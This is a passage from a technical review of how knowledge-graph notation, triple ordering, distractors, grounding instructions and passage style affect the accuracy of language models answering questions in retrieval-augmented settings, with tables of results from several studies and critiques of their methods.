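| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 16.7 |

Markowitz and colleagues emphasise that choosing the right format can improve a model's overall score by up to 17.5 points, and that the best format varies from model to model. Both statements are correct, but the scores for the list, JSON and YAML never differ by more than 2.7 points for any model. Each score is based on 1,000 answers and has a margin of error of about three points either way, so most of these small differences could be chance. JSON-LD is Nova Pro's best format by only 0.7 points.

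The large gaps are between those three formats and the two that use identifiers, Turtle and JSON-LD. To check one triple in Turtle or JSON-LD, a model may have to look up three names, and the prompts are also much longer. Either the lookups or the length could explain why models made more mistakes with these two formats, even when they only had to say whether a triple was present.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro handled identifiers well and did better with them on some tasks. With real names, Claude found the entity with the most links 59% of the time in Turtle and 37% in the plain list. Nova Pro found the shortest path 50% of the time in Turtle and 15% in the list. Scoring hid a similar effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which got close to zero on shortest paths in every format because it often ignored the instructions for presenting its answers. When Markowitz and colleagues accepted such answers,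 Llama did very well with Turtle and JSON-LD. They suspect that these formats have some real advantage for finding paths, but they don't identify it.

### When the graph changes along with its notation

Henselmann, Dorsch and Harth (2025) found a much larger effect in *Impact of Knowledge Graph Representations on Question Answering with Language Models*. Changing how the same knowledge was represented raised F1 from 17.6% to 44.5%. Their model was an agent that worked in steps and could search the graph for a keyword, fetch the triples around an entity, or run a SPARQL query. Its task was to write a correct query, which software ran on the whole graph to get the answer. The 27-point gain therefore doesn't measure how format affects a model that answers from facts in its prompt.

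Henselmann and colleagues built a graph of companies in the semiconductor industry so that the model could not have learned its contents in training. The graph has between 32,000 and 48,000 triples, depending on the version. They wrote 58 questions, gave them to an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged the results of five runs.

One question asked for companies in Germany. In the default graph, a company links to its registered site, the site links to a region, and the region links upwards, possibly through other regions, to Germany. All these links point towards Germany. Fetching Germany returned only its outgoing links, so the agent saw no sign of the companies. The experimenters tried several changes:

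| Version of the graph | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Default, showing outgoing links only | 17.6 |
| Incoming links shown too, with more detail about classes and relations | 31.7 |
| The same, with shortcut links | 40.2 |
| The same, with shortcut and inverse links | 44.5 |
| The same, with shortcut links, inverse links and written comments | 40.9 |

A shortcut link directly joins two things that were several hops apart, for example by stating that a company is located in Germany. An inverse link repeats an existing fact in the other direction. Both add triples without adding new knowledge. Henselmann and colleagues changed G in the notation y = model(template, f(G), q), whereas a test of format changes only f. An equivalent shortcut for Marie Curie would be a triple linking her directly to Poland as her country of birth. The model would then not have to join two facts, whatever notation the triple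 was in.

The result is still useful for designing knowledge graphs, though it isn't a general recipe. Scores on questions about companies' financial figures, which the graph stored in a more complicated pattern, never exceeded 6.9%. The written comments either made no difference or lowered the scores, although one might expect them to help a language model.

### Seven formats with newer models

In September 2026, Canedo directly tested how format affects question answering, using models from 2025 and 2026. The experiment used 125 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 and QALD-10, each with a subgraph of about 50 triples. Six models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every question in seven formats, for 5,250 trials. Canedo built the subgraphs from the datasets' own SPARQL queries, without a retriever, so every format presented the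 same facts. The score was token F1, from 0 to 1, adjusted for questions with several answers.

Five formats had nearly the same average score, between 0.580 and 0.589: prose made by stringing labels together, a table with vertical bars, Turtle, N-Triples, and Cypher (a language for another kind of graph database). JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495. N-Triples was the longest format, so length doesn't explain the lower scores.

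The gap came mainly from the simplest questions. On one-hop questions, the best format scored 0.234 higher than the worst. Models scored about 0.88 on these questions with prose, so the worst format must have scored around 0.65. On three-hop questions, the gap was only 0.036. However, the three-hop questions come from a different dataset, and many of their subgraphs lack part of the answer, which no format can supply. The smaller gap therefore doesn't establish that format stops mattering once a question needs reasoning.

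Canedo attributes the one-hop gap to JSON-LD and RDF/XML giving relations only as Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received". Among the five formats that Canedo classes as having readable relation names, the one-hop spread was 0.021, less than a tenth of the spread across all seven.

This explanation fits KG-LLM-Bench, where the three formats with readable names were also close together. But Canedo's own printed samples raise a problem. The samples for Turtle and RDF/XML write the same fact about a Korean university like this:

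```
Turtle:   wdt:P17 wd:Q884;  # South Korea
RDF/XML:  <wdt:P17 rdf:resource="wd:Q884"></wdt:P17> <!-- South Korea-->
```

Both lines name the country in a comment and give the relation only as P17, yet Turtle scored highest of the seven formats and RDF/XML scored lowest. If the models were given exactly these lines, missing relation names cannot explain the difference, and something about the syntax of RDF/XML must have made it harder to read. But the full Turtle prompts may have defined the codes outside the sample, since Canedo's text lists Turtle among the formats with readable names.

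The format also affected how accurately models cited their evidence. The prompt asked for the triples behind each answer, and Canedo measured the share of cited triples that were in the subgraph. This was about 0.90 for prose and for the table, but only 0.80 for Turtle, despite Turtle's high score for answers. Cypher initially scored lowest, at 0.686, because the scoring program rejected correct citations written in Cypher's notation. Fixing this raised the figure to 0.839. Comparisons of formats can easily go wrong this way, because models tend to copy the notation they are given and the scoring program may not recognise it.

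### How to separate names from syntax

Even if Canedo's description of the formats is right, the experiment cannot tell us whether the names or the syntax caused the gap. Every format with readable relation names had one kind of syntax, and every format without them had another. What is missing is a 2×2 experiment, which combines each kind of name with each kind of syntax. For the fact that Warsaw is in Poland, the four versions could be:

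| | Relation name | Relation code |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Warsaw country Poland | Warsaw P17 Poland |
| JSON-LD | "country": {"label": "Poland"} | "P17": {"label": "Poland"} |

Canedo ran the top-left and bottom-right versions, but not the other two. Suppose that replacing names with codes lowers the score by n in prose, and that replacing prose with JSON-LD lowers it by s when the names are readable. There may also be an extra loss, i, when both changes happen together, perhaps because an unfamiliar code is harder to interpret inside a lot of punctuation. The four scores are then:

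- prose with names: m
- prose with codes: m − n
- JSON-LD with names: m − s
- JSON-LD with codes: m − n − s − i

The existing data give only the difference between the first and last of these, n + s + i, which averages about 0.08 over all questions. That difference could be due to names, syntax, or both. With all four scores, one could calculate each part by subtraction. For instance, if JSON-LD with readable names scored as well as prose, s would be zero and the syntax would be harmless by itself.

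Testing the two missing versions with the same questions and models would add 1,500 trials to the 5,250 that Canedo has already run. Canedo proposes a somewhat larger design that would add readable names to both JSON-LD and RDF/XML and put bare codes into both prose and Cypher. That design would be better because it would also show whether the two weak notations behave alike.

The models' training data probably included Wikidata's codes, so they may be able to interpret a common code such as P17 ("country") but not a rarer one. A company's private graph might use codes that were in no model's training data, and then the loss from leaving out names would presumably be larger. KG-LLM-Bench instead defined every code in the prompt, and the model had to look up the definitions. Neither experiment compared codes with and without definitions while keeping everything else the same.

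### Why the studies disagree

Results on prose conflict mostly because studies use the word for different things. Canedo's "prose" is a list of triples without brackets, so it unsurprisingly did about as well as a table. Baek and colleagues used a verbaliser that wrote real sentences, and the results ranged from 5.5 points worse than triples to 2.9 points better. The rewriters in the *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* experiments also ranged from harmful to helpful. With the human-written documents that Dai and colleagues used, scores fell by as much as 25.6 points, but those documents contained a great deal besides the relevant facts.

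These results make sense if accuracy depends on whether the rewriting keeps the needed facts and makes them easy to find. A rewriter that changes the meaning of some triples, as Ieng and colleagues saw with their simple prompt, can lower scores by several points even if the model reads sentences well. Good rewriting can also help in ways that have little to do with English as a format, such as putting related facts together.

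The tasks differ as well. Counting links and finding paths require the model to use many triples at once, so their arrangement in the text matters. In a one-hop question, the model needs to find one fact and understand its relation, so readable names matter more than arrangement. Results from *Talk like a Graph*, or from the counting tasks in KG-LLM-Bench, therefore do not necessarily apply to ordinary question answering.

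Finally, the studies cover very different generations of models. Herbst and colleagues isolate the effect of syntax best, because they changed nothing else. They compared a standard plain-text encoding with JSON and the code conventions of two Python graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. Qwen-7B, a small model, did best with JSON, at 34%. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss did best with JSON and NetworkX. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 88% with every notation except PyG, where it did worse. This suggests that models become less sensitive to syntax as they improve.

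A larger study of a neighbouring task found much the same. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, gave models descriptions of databases and asked them to write queries in SQL, the standard database language. The descriptions were in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens. Average accuracy was 75.4%, 74.9%, 72.3% and 72.3% respectively. Over 9,649 trials these differences were well within chance (p = 0.484), as *Notation Matters* (2026) reports in its review of such formats. Some individual models were more sensitive:

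| Model | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Best format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83 | 85 | JSON |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 88 | JSON |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 92 | YAML |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 84 | YAML |
| Qwen3 32B | 45 | 54 | YAML |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59 | 72 | Markdown |

An average over models can therefore hide differences between them, because some models gain from a format while others lose. TOON was not the best choice for any model, perhaps partly because the models were less familiar with it. *Notation Matters* describes another study in which models that had not seen TOON in training made more structural errors when they wrote it, though the errors were smaller in larger models. Writing a notation is harder than reading it, so this is only indirect evidence about how well models read retrieved facts in TOON.

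### What holds for models of 2025 and 2026

For factual questions, capable recent models probably do about equally well with any common format that keeps the names readable. Canedo's five leading formats differed by less than 0.01 on average. A developer choosing between plain triples and a simple table for a model like GPT-5 can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as length.

The choice of format still matters for smaller models. In Canedo's experiment, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.160 for the three smaller models and 0.062 for the three larger ones. McMillan found gaps of 10 to 20 points for open models, against 1.6 to 5.4 for the strongest commercial ones. The best format also varied from one open model to another, so it is risky to rely on a recommendation made for a different model. Developers would learn more from testing the formats on a few hundred of their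 own questions, provided the scorer can read every format the model might reply in.

Adding readable names is the safest improvement, though nobody has yet isolated its effect. A developer can keep JSON-LD, for example, and write "country" beside P17. Canedo notes that looking up labels takes less work than replacing the software that writes out the graph. Adding them probably does little harm beyond making the prompt longer.

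Some of the older findings may no longer apply. None of these studies compared documents with triples on a model newer than the GPT-4 generation, and the counting results in KG-LLM-Bench all come from 2024 models. Newer models may count long lists more reliably in any notation, which would reduce the advantage of grouped formats. They may also be better at finding a fact in a long document, which would shrink the 16-point lead that triples gave GPT-4 on one-hop DocRED questions.

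## Do the order and amount of evidence, and the instruction around it, matter?

Using the same 125 questions as the format experiment, Canedo tested the order of the triples, how many to include, and what the prompt tells the model to do with them. Order and amount hardly changed the answers. Leaving out the answer path made them far worse, and the grounding instruction had a large effect when the prompt contained no facts.

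### Putting the triples in order

Canedo compared shuffling the triples at random with putting those on the answer path together at the start. In the running example, the ordered list would begin with the facts that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, whereas a shuffle might put the two facts about Paris between them. Across 3,000 trials with about 50 triples each, the average F1 differed by 0.006. In prose, which keeps whatever order the experimenter chooses, it differed by 0.003 in the opposite direction. Canedo ran another 3,000 trials with the subgraphs padded to 200 triples using facts from other questions, and the difference was still only 0.005.

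Dai and colleagues had tried a similar approach with older models. They trained a small model to rate how relevant each triple was to the question, listed the triples from most to least relevant, and told the answering model about this order. Compared with a random order, this raised exact match on LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro by 2 to 5 points for the two Vicuna models, but lowered ChatGPT's scores by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

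Order matters far more when the task is to solve a problem about the graph itself. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5 lists of links between numbered nodes. They listed the links at random, breadth-first (nearest nodes first) or depth-first (one path as far as it goes, then the next). These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five styles of prompt:

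| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two nodes are connected | 78.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Say whether the graph contains a loop | 64.5 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Arrange the nodes so that every link points forwards | 46.9 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Find the shortest path | 30.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 |

*GraCoRe* (2024), another benchmark of graph problems, also reports that sequential order often beats random order, most clearly when the model has to find a path.

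For example, suppose the question is whether node 1 is connected to node 7. If the edge list is (1, 2), (2, 5), (5, 7), the model can trace the connection in one pass. If it is (5, 7), (1, 2), (2, 5), the model reads about node 5 before anything links it to node 1, and has to go back later. Herbst and colleagues found that shuffling hurt performance much less with adjacency lists, which keep each node's neighbours together, than with edge lists.

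Ge and colleagues also checked whether a good order gives away the answer, since a breadth-first list may contain parts of the shortest path in sequence. Accuracy was 78.6% when they listed the links in order of the shortest path, compared with 67.5% for breadth-first order with the same prompt. They argue that overlap with the answer can't be the whole explanation, because even this order fell well short of 100%. But listing the links along the longest path did no better than shuffling them, so an orderly list seems to help mainly when its order suits the task.

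These results are compatible with Canedo's because the effect of order, like that of format, depends on the task. Of Canedo's 125 questions, 46 need only one hop, which leaves hardly any sequence for a shuffle to break up. Finding the shortest path between numbered nodes, by contrast, may mean tracing dozens of links that look alike. Ge and colleagues saw some sign of this difference within GPT-3.5. The best order for each dataset beat random order by 21 points on the shortest-path task, but by only 3 to 11 points when the model had to guess a research paper's category from the papers linked to it.

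The models also differ. Canedo's are from 2025 and 2026, and Herbst and colleagues found that larger general models were less affected by changes of this kind than small ones trained for graph problems. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, fine-tuned a small language model to follow links through a graph and retrieve a piece of text at the end. Its accuracy varied by up to 57 points depending on the order of the nodes, even though this task is quite similar to answering a multi-hop question. It is therefore unsafe to assume that order is harmless for a small model. Separating the effect of the task from that of the model would require testing the same models on both kinds of task.

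### Where the evidence sits in a long prompt

Fifty triples written as prose take up only about 650 tokens. Prompts with many retrieved documents are much longer, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues found that models used them unevenly. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document came first or last and lowest when it came in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, measured it again with Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, and 20 documents:

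| Position of the relevant document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |

They found the same weakness in the Qwen2.5 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, and reduced it by fine-tuning on shuffled documents.

For stronger models the pattern has mostly gone. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, gives accuracy by the position of the relevant paragraph:

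| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.4 | 77.4 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 scored almost the same wherever the evidence was placed, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best when it was in the middle. Only GLM-4.5 did much worse there. Scores on questions that required two paragraphs didn't consistently dip in the middle either. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80% of the time when both paragraphs were in the middle, 75% when both were at the beginning and 71% when both were at the end.

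Smaller models can still have a strong position preference, and it need not be U-shaped. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures using ten retrieved passages. The model scored 9 points higher with one useful passage in first place than with two in fifth and tenth place. In practice the effect may be weaker, because a real retriever also puts misleading passages in the favoured positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding that position bias becomes marginal under such conditions.

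The position of the question also matters. Most RAG prompts put it after the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem either at the end or in the middle of a long prompt. When the prompt included 64,000 tokens of other problems with solutions, moving the problem to the middle lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 by at most 4 points, but lowered MiMo-V2.5-Pro's by 32. When the other problems had no solutions, the move lowered all four models' scores by between 16 and 56 points.

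That second result probably reflects confusion over the task more than overlooked text. A prompt full of unanswered problems may not make clear which one the model should solve, and in an earlier set of five models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Repeating the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. This is a good reason to keep the question at the end of a RAG prompt, but it is weak evidence on whether models miss retrieved text in the middle.

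### Unrelated triples and missing ones

Retrieval can return irrelevant triples, which lowers precision (the share of retrieved triples that are relevant), or miss needed ones, which lowers recall (the share of needed triples that are retrieved). Developers usually have to trade one measure against the other, since a wider search finds more needed triples but also more irrelevant ones.

Canedo tested precision by keeping 50 triples in the prompt and always including the answer path. The remaining places initially held facts about nearby things in the graph. Canedo then replaced some or all of these with triples from another question's subgraph and ran four of the six models on each version:

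| Nearby triples replaced | F1 | Share of cited triples found in the subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| All | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). Answers from memory might have masked a real effect, so Canedo also looked at the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph. On those questions, F1 changed by +0.015 (−0.035 to +0.066).

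This result does not establish that precision is unimportant, however. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 places on average, so even in the last row only about half of the triples come from elsewhere. The triples that Canedo removed were also distractors, and possibly harder ones. In the running example, the sweep would replace (Paris, capital of, France), which could lead a model to the wrong country, with something like (Mount Fuji, country, Japan), which is easy to ignore. The experiment therefore compares related distractors with unrelated ones, and gives little evidence of how much either kind harms performance.

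A better way to test how much distractors lower scores is to remove them altogether, as Canedo did in a separate experiment on subgraph size. The software skipped any question whose subgraph was too small for a given size, so each condition contained different questions and the overall scores (0.591 for the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.649 with 50) cannot be compared directly. On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, the scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730 respectively. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the interval for the change from the path alone to 25 triples runs from −0.075 to +0.029, so a perfect filter could still add a few points. Going from 50 triples to 200 changed F1 by only 0.007.

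Models did far worse when the subgraph left out the answer path. When Canedo replaced each subgraph with one from another question, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under a strict template, which tells the model to use only the supplied facts. Under a permissive template, which lets the model combine the facts with its own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Almost all of the remaining score came from memory, as models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. Models would be unable to answer most questions about a company's private graph from memory.

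Canedo attributes the score of 0.005 to models declining to answer, as the strict template requires, rather than inventing answers from irrelevant facts. This is hard to reconcile with Canedo's warning that models do not signal when a subgraph is wrong, since a refusal is a fairly clear signal. The warning is more convincing for a subgraph with plausible but false facts about the right subject, which Canedo did not test.

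Taken at face value, these figures suggest how to spend a retrieval budget. If a retriever includes the answer path with probability r, and everything else stays the same, the expected F1 under the strict template is roughly:

F1 = 0.579r + 0.005(1 − r)

Raising r from 0.7 to 0.8 would add about 0.057 to F1, whereas replacing all the distractors changed it by 0.003. But the formula treats the path as either complete or absent. A real retriever often finds only part of it, such as the fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw but not that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model might then supply the missing step from memory. Canedo did not test such cases.

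Dai and colleagues came closer to them by damaging subgraphs gradually. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the nodes at random, without sparing the answer path. Exact match on LC-QuAD 2.0 fell as follows:

| Nodes deleted | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 43.0 | 32.8 |
| 10% | 47.8 | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| 50% | 40.8 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| 90% | 19.2 | 18.5 | 13.2 |

They concluded that larger models are less robust, because ChatGPT lost 31 points and Vicuna 7B only 20. But ChatGPT started with a higher score. Relative to their starting scores, ChatGPT lost 62%, Vicuna 13B 57% and Vicuna 7B 60%, and the figures on KQAPro are nearly the same. The larger models were therefore not clearly less robust in this experiment, and they still gave at least as many correct answers as the smaller ones at every level of damage in the table.

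Dai and colleagues also replaced nodes with unrelated ones, which turns true facts into false ones, and they report that this did more harm than deletion. On the two larger datasets, however, the total loss differed by at most 1.5 points between the two, and replacement did slightly less harm for Vicuna 13B on KQAPro.

Even this experiment doesn't show how accuracy depends on recall, because the percentage of nodes deleted is a poor guide to how often the path to the answer survived. A one-hop question involves at least two nodes, the one it names and the answer. Deleting half of all nodes at random leaves both in place only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), yet ChatGPT kept four fifths of its score. Some answers may have appeared in several places, and the model may have known or guessed others.

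Neither experiment used a real retriever, and all the unrelated triples for a given question in Canedo's sweep came from a single other question. Actual search errors are likely to be more varied and closer to the subject. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did use a real retriever, on 500 *SQuAD* questions with text passages instead of triples:

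| Passages retrieved | Correct source found | Answer present in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.426 |

Retrieving more passages kept improving recall, but the answers got worse after the third. The answering model was flan-t5-base, which is small and old, and the software cut off any input beyond 512 tokens. With five passages the average input was already 470 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so some prompts may have lost part of it. The result is therefore weak evidence against favouring recall with current models, though extra evidence can't help them either once the prompt is full.

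### Telling the model to use only the supplied facts

In another experiment, Canedo kept the strict template, with its instruction to "answer using only the provided facts", but replaced the facts with the sentence "No facts are available." Average F1 was 0.035, compared with 0.299 on the same questions with a plain prompt that let models answer to the best of their knowledge. A reworded grounding instruction, "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below", gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

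The models were mostly following the prompt. The grounding sentence may not explain the whole effect, because the strict template also required a list of supporting triples, which no model could provide without inventing them. Canedo did not test the two separately.

In a working system, the finding applies when a search returns nothing and the developer has to choose between a model that declines to answer and one that answers from memory. F1 isn't enough to make this choice, because a refusal and a confident mistake both score zero. The plain prompt's F1 of 0.299 reflects the correct answers it recovered, but not how many people its wrong answers would have misled. For a company's internal records, where the model has little relevant knowledge to recall, the strict instruction loses very few correct answers.

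Developers more often want to know how much the instruction hurts performance when retrieval succeeds. Canedo tried to measure this but could not get a reliable figure, because the scoring program treated replies to the two templates differently.

Zhou and colleagues (2023), cited by Canedo, also found that changing only the phrasing of an instruction affected how faithfully models followed the context. According to Canedo, *ClashEval* (2024) found that models gave up their own knowledge in favour of retrieved text about 60% of the time. Because following the context is harmful when the evidence is wrong, some researchers now aim for models that trust it only when it is reliable. Canedo tested only the strict and permissive extremes of instruction. An instruction between them might ask the model to prefer the supplied facts but say when it is relying on its own knowledge.

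### Asking for evidence or reasoning first

Canedo also tested a variant in which the model had to list its evidence before answering instead of afterwards. The share of cited triples that were in the subgraph rose by 0.028, but F1 fell by 0.021. This trade-off might be acceptable for a service that shows users its sources, though both changes are small.

Another variant used an instruction to "think step by step" and follow connections one hop at a time. This lowered F1 by 0.020 on two-hop questions, 0.043 on three-hop questions and 0.031 on four-hop questions. A pilot with two models had suggested a gain at two hops, but it disappeared when Canedo ran all six. Canedo attributes the drop to the extra steps compounding errors. But with only 36, 29 and 12 questions at these depths, differences of this size could easily be chance. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini already reason before they reply, so the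 instruction may add nothing for them.

Finally, Canedo split each multi-hop question into steps and gave the model only the correct triples for each step, along with its previous answer. For the running example, the model would first see where Marie Curie was born, answer "Warsaw", and then see which country has Warsaw as its capital. F1 was 0.520, lower than the 0.578 with the whole subgraph and the 0.604 with the whole answer path and no distractors. A wrong answer at the first step probably carries over to the next, and the model can no longer check it against the other facts. This is a reason not to split up a subgraph that fits in the prompt. It doesn't count against systems such as *Search-R1*, in which the model decides what to look up next and can search again if a result looks wrong.

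## Does the style or layout of a retrieved passage change the answer?

An encyclopaedia and a blog can state the same fact in different words, and software can pass either one to a model as plain text, JSON or HTML. In about 4% to 17% of cases where a single passage contains the answer, these differences change whether a small model answers correctly. Gains and losses often cancel out, so the average score may barely change. Style and format have a larger effect when passages contradict each other and the model has to choose between them.

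### Changing a passage but not its meaning

The most systematic test of a single passage comes from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. By spurious features they mean properties of a passage that don't affect its meaning. Their procedure, called SURE, works as follows:

1. They chose 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Mistral-7B could answer half of them from memory and could not answer the other half.
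2. A retriever fetched 100 Wikipedia passages for each question, which made 100,000 pairs of a question and a passage.
3. Software produced altered copies of each passage.
4. A language model checked whether the original implied the copy and the copy implied the original. If either check failed, the pair was dropped.
5. A program checked the gold answer. If the original contained it, the copy had to contain it too, and if the original lacked it, the copy had to lack it.
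6. The model under test answered once from the original and once from the copy. A reply counted as correct if it contained a gold answer.

The two-way check in step 4 catches lost detail. If "born in Warsaw, Poland" became "born in Poland", the original would imply the copy, but not the reverse. Step 5 catches changed names, such as "President Roosevelt" becoming "Roosevelt". Together the checks removed about 21% of the pairs that differed in style, but only about 1% of those that differed in format.

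There were 13 kinds of change, in five groups:

- Style: simpler language, or a formal academic tone.
- Source: a paraphrase by Llama 3.1 70B, or by the answering model itself.
- Sentence order: reversed, random, or rearranged by a language model.
- Format: JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
- Metadata: an added date, or an added web address from Wikipedia or Twitter.

### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

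Yang and colleagues sort the pairs by what happened to the answer. The win rate is the share that went from wrong to right, and the lose rate is the share that went from right to wrong. The robustness rate is the share for which neither happened. Suppose that a model answers five questions from plain text and again from HTML:

| Question | Plain text | HTML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | No change |
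| 2 | Right | Right | No change |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Loss |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Win |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | No change |

Accuracy is 60% both times, but one of the five answers changed from wrong to right and another from right to wrong, so the win and lose rates are 20% each and the robustness rate is 60%. The change in accuracy always equals the win rate minus the lose rate.

Question 5 counts as "no change" even if the model gave two different wrong answers. Robustness rates are therefore very high, often above 99%, when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The more useful figures are for passages that do. These are the averages for each group, in per cent, on questions that the model could also answer from memory:

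| Change | Mistral 7B: robust | Lose | Win | Llama 3.1 8B: robust | Lose | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 84.3 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Source | 87.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Sentence order | 91.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 92.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Format | 89.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 88.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Metadata | 93.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Robustness was within two points of these figures on questions that the models could not answer from memory, so prior knowledge gave little protection.

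Some changes raised Llama's accuracy, by 1.4 points for simpler language and 2.4 points for an academic tone. These changes are opposites, so reading level is unlikely to be the reason. Llama 3.1 70B wrote both versions, and its plain paraphrases helped by a similar amount, so perhaps rewriting by a larger model makes the answer easier to find.

The effect of format differed greatly between notations, which the averages don't show. HTML lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for Llama and 5.6 for Mistral. Markdown, which marks headings and lists with a few symbols, raised Llama's accuracy by 3.1 points and hardly affected Mistral's.

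The metadata results are harder to interpret. The templates for dates and addresses are HTML, and the "original" scores in that comparison almost exactly match the scores for HTML passages, so the baseline seems to have been HTML already. If so, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a date to plain text. Some flips in every group may also be random, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which allows slight variation between runs. Running the unchanged passages twice would show how many answers flip by chance.

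### Larger models and reasoning

To test more models cheaply, Yang and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, SIG_Wiki. For each change, it contains 100 pairs on which both small models had flipped. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 on it, and all six were sensitive to some changes. GPT-4o, for example, had a robustness rate of 89% when the passage came with a Twitter address. Because the pairs were chosen to be hard, these models would probably flip less often on ordinary passages.

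They also tried two methods that make a model reason before answering. Chain-of-Note has it write notes on the evidence first, and DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length. The robustness rates were:

| Change | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with Chain-of-Note | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 78.5 | 74.0 | 96.5 | 84.5 |
| Source | 76.0 | 81.7 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
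| Sentence order | 88.6 | 66.7 | 95.6 | 83.3 |
| Format | 92.5 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Metadata | 95.0 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 |

Reasoning made the answers less stable in every comparison but one. Yang and colleagues conclude that such techniques don't solve the problem. However, a long chain of reasoning can vary between runs even when the passage is identical, so R1's lower scores may partly reflect that variation rather than sensitivity to style.

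Among Qwen2.5 models, robustness generally rose with size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but fell at 72 billion for style, source and sentence order. None of these models is from 2026, so current ones may well be more robust.

### Training a model to ignore the changes

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, using more than 30,000 training examples made from pairs on which answers had flipped. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the correct answer from both the original passage and the altered copy. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one, again with both passages. Besides SIG_Wiki, they tested the results on SIG_Trivial, which has questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, and web pages found by Bing. The robustness rates were:

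| Test set and model | Style | Source | Order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG_Wiki, before training | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| SIG_Wiki, supervised | 96.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SIG_Wiki, DPO | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, before training | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, supervised | 88.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
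| SIG_Trivial, DPO | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |

Llama started at 10% because SIG_Wiki consists of pairs on which it had failed, so the rise to 96.5% is less impressive than it looks. The metadata score should then have started low too, but it didn't, so those pairs were presumably chosen or run differently. The training data and SIG_Wiki also seem to draw on the same 1,000 questions. If the questions overlapped, the model could have learned the answers themselves.

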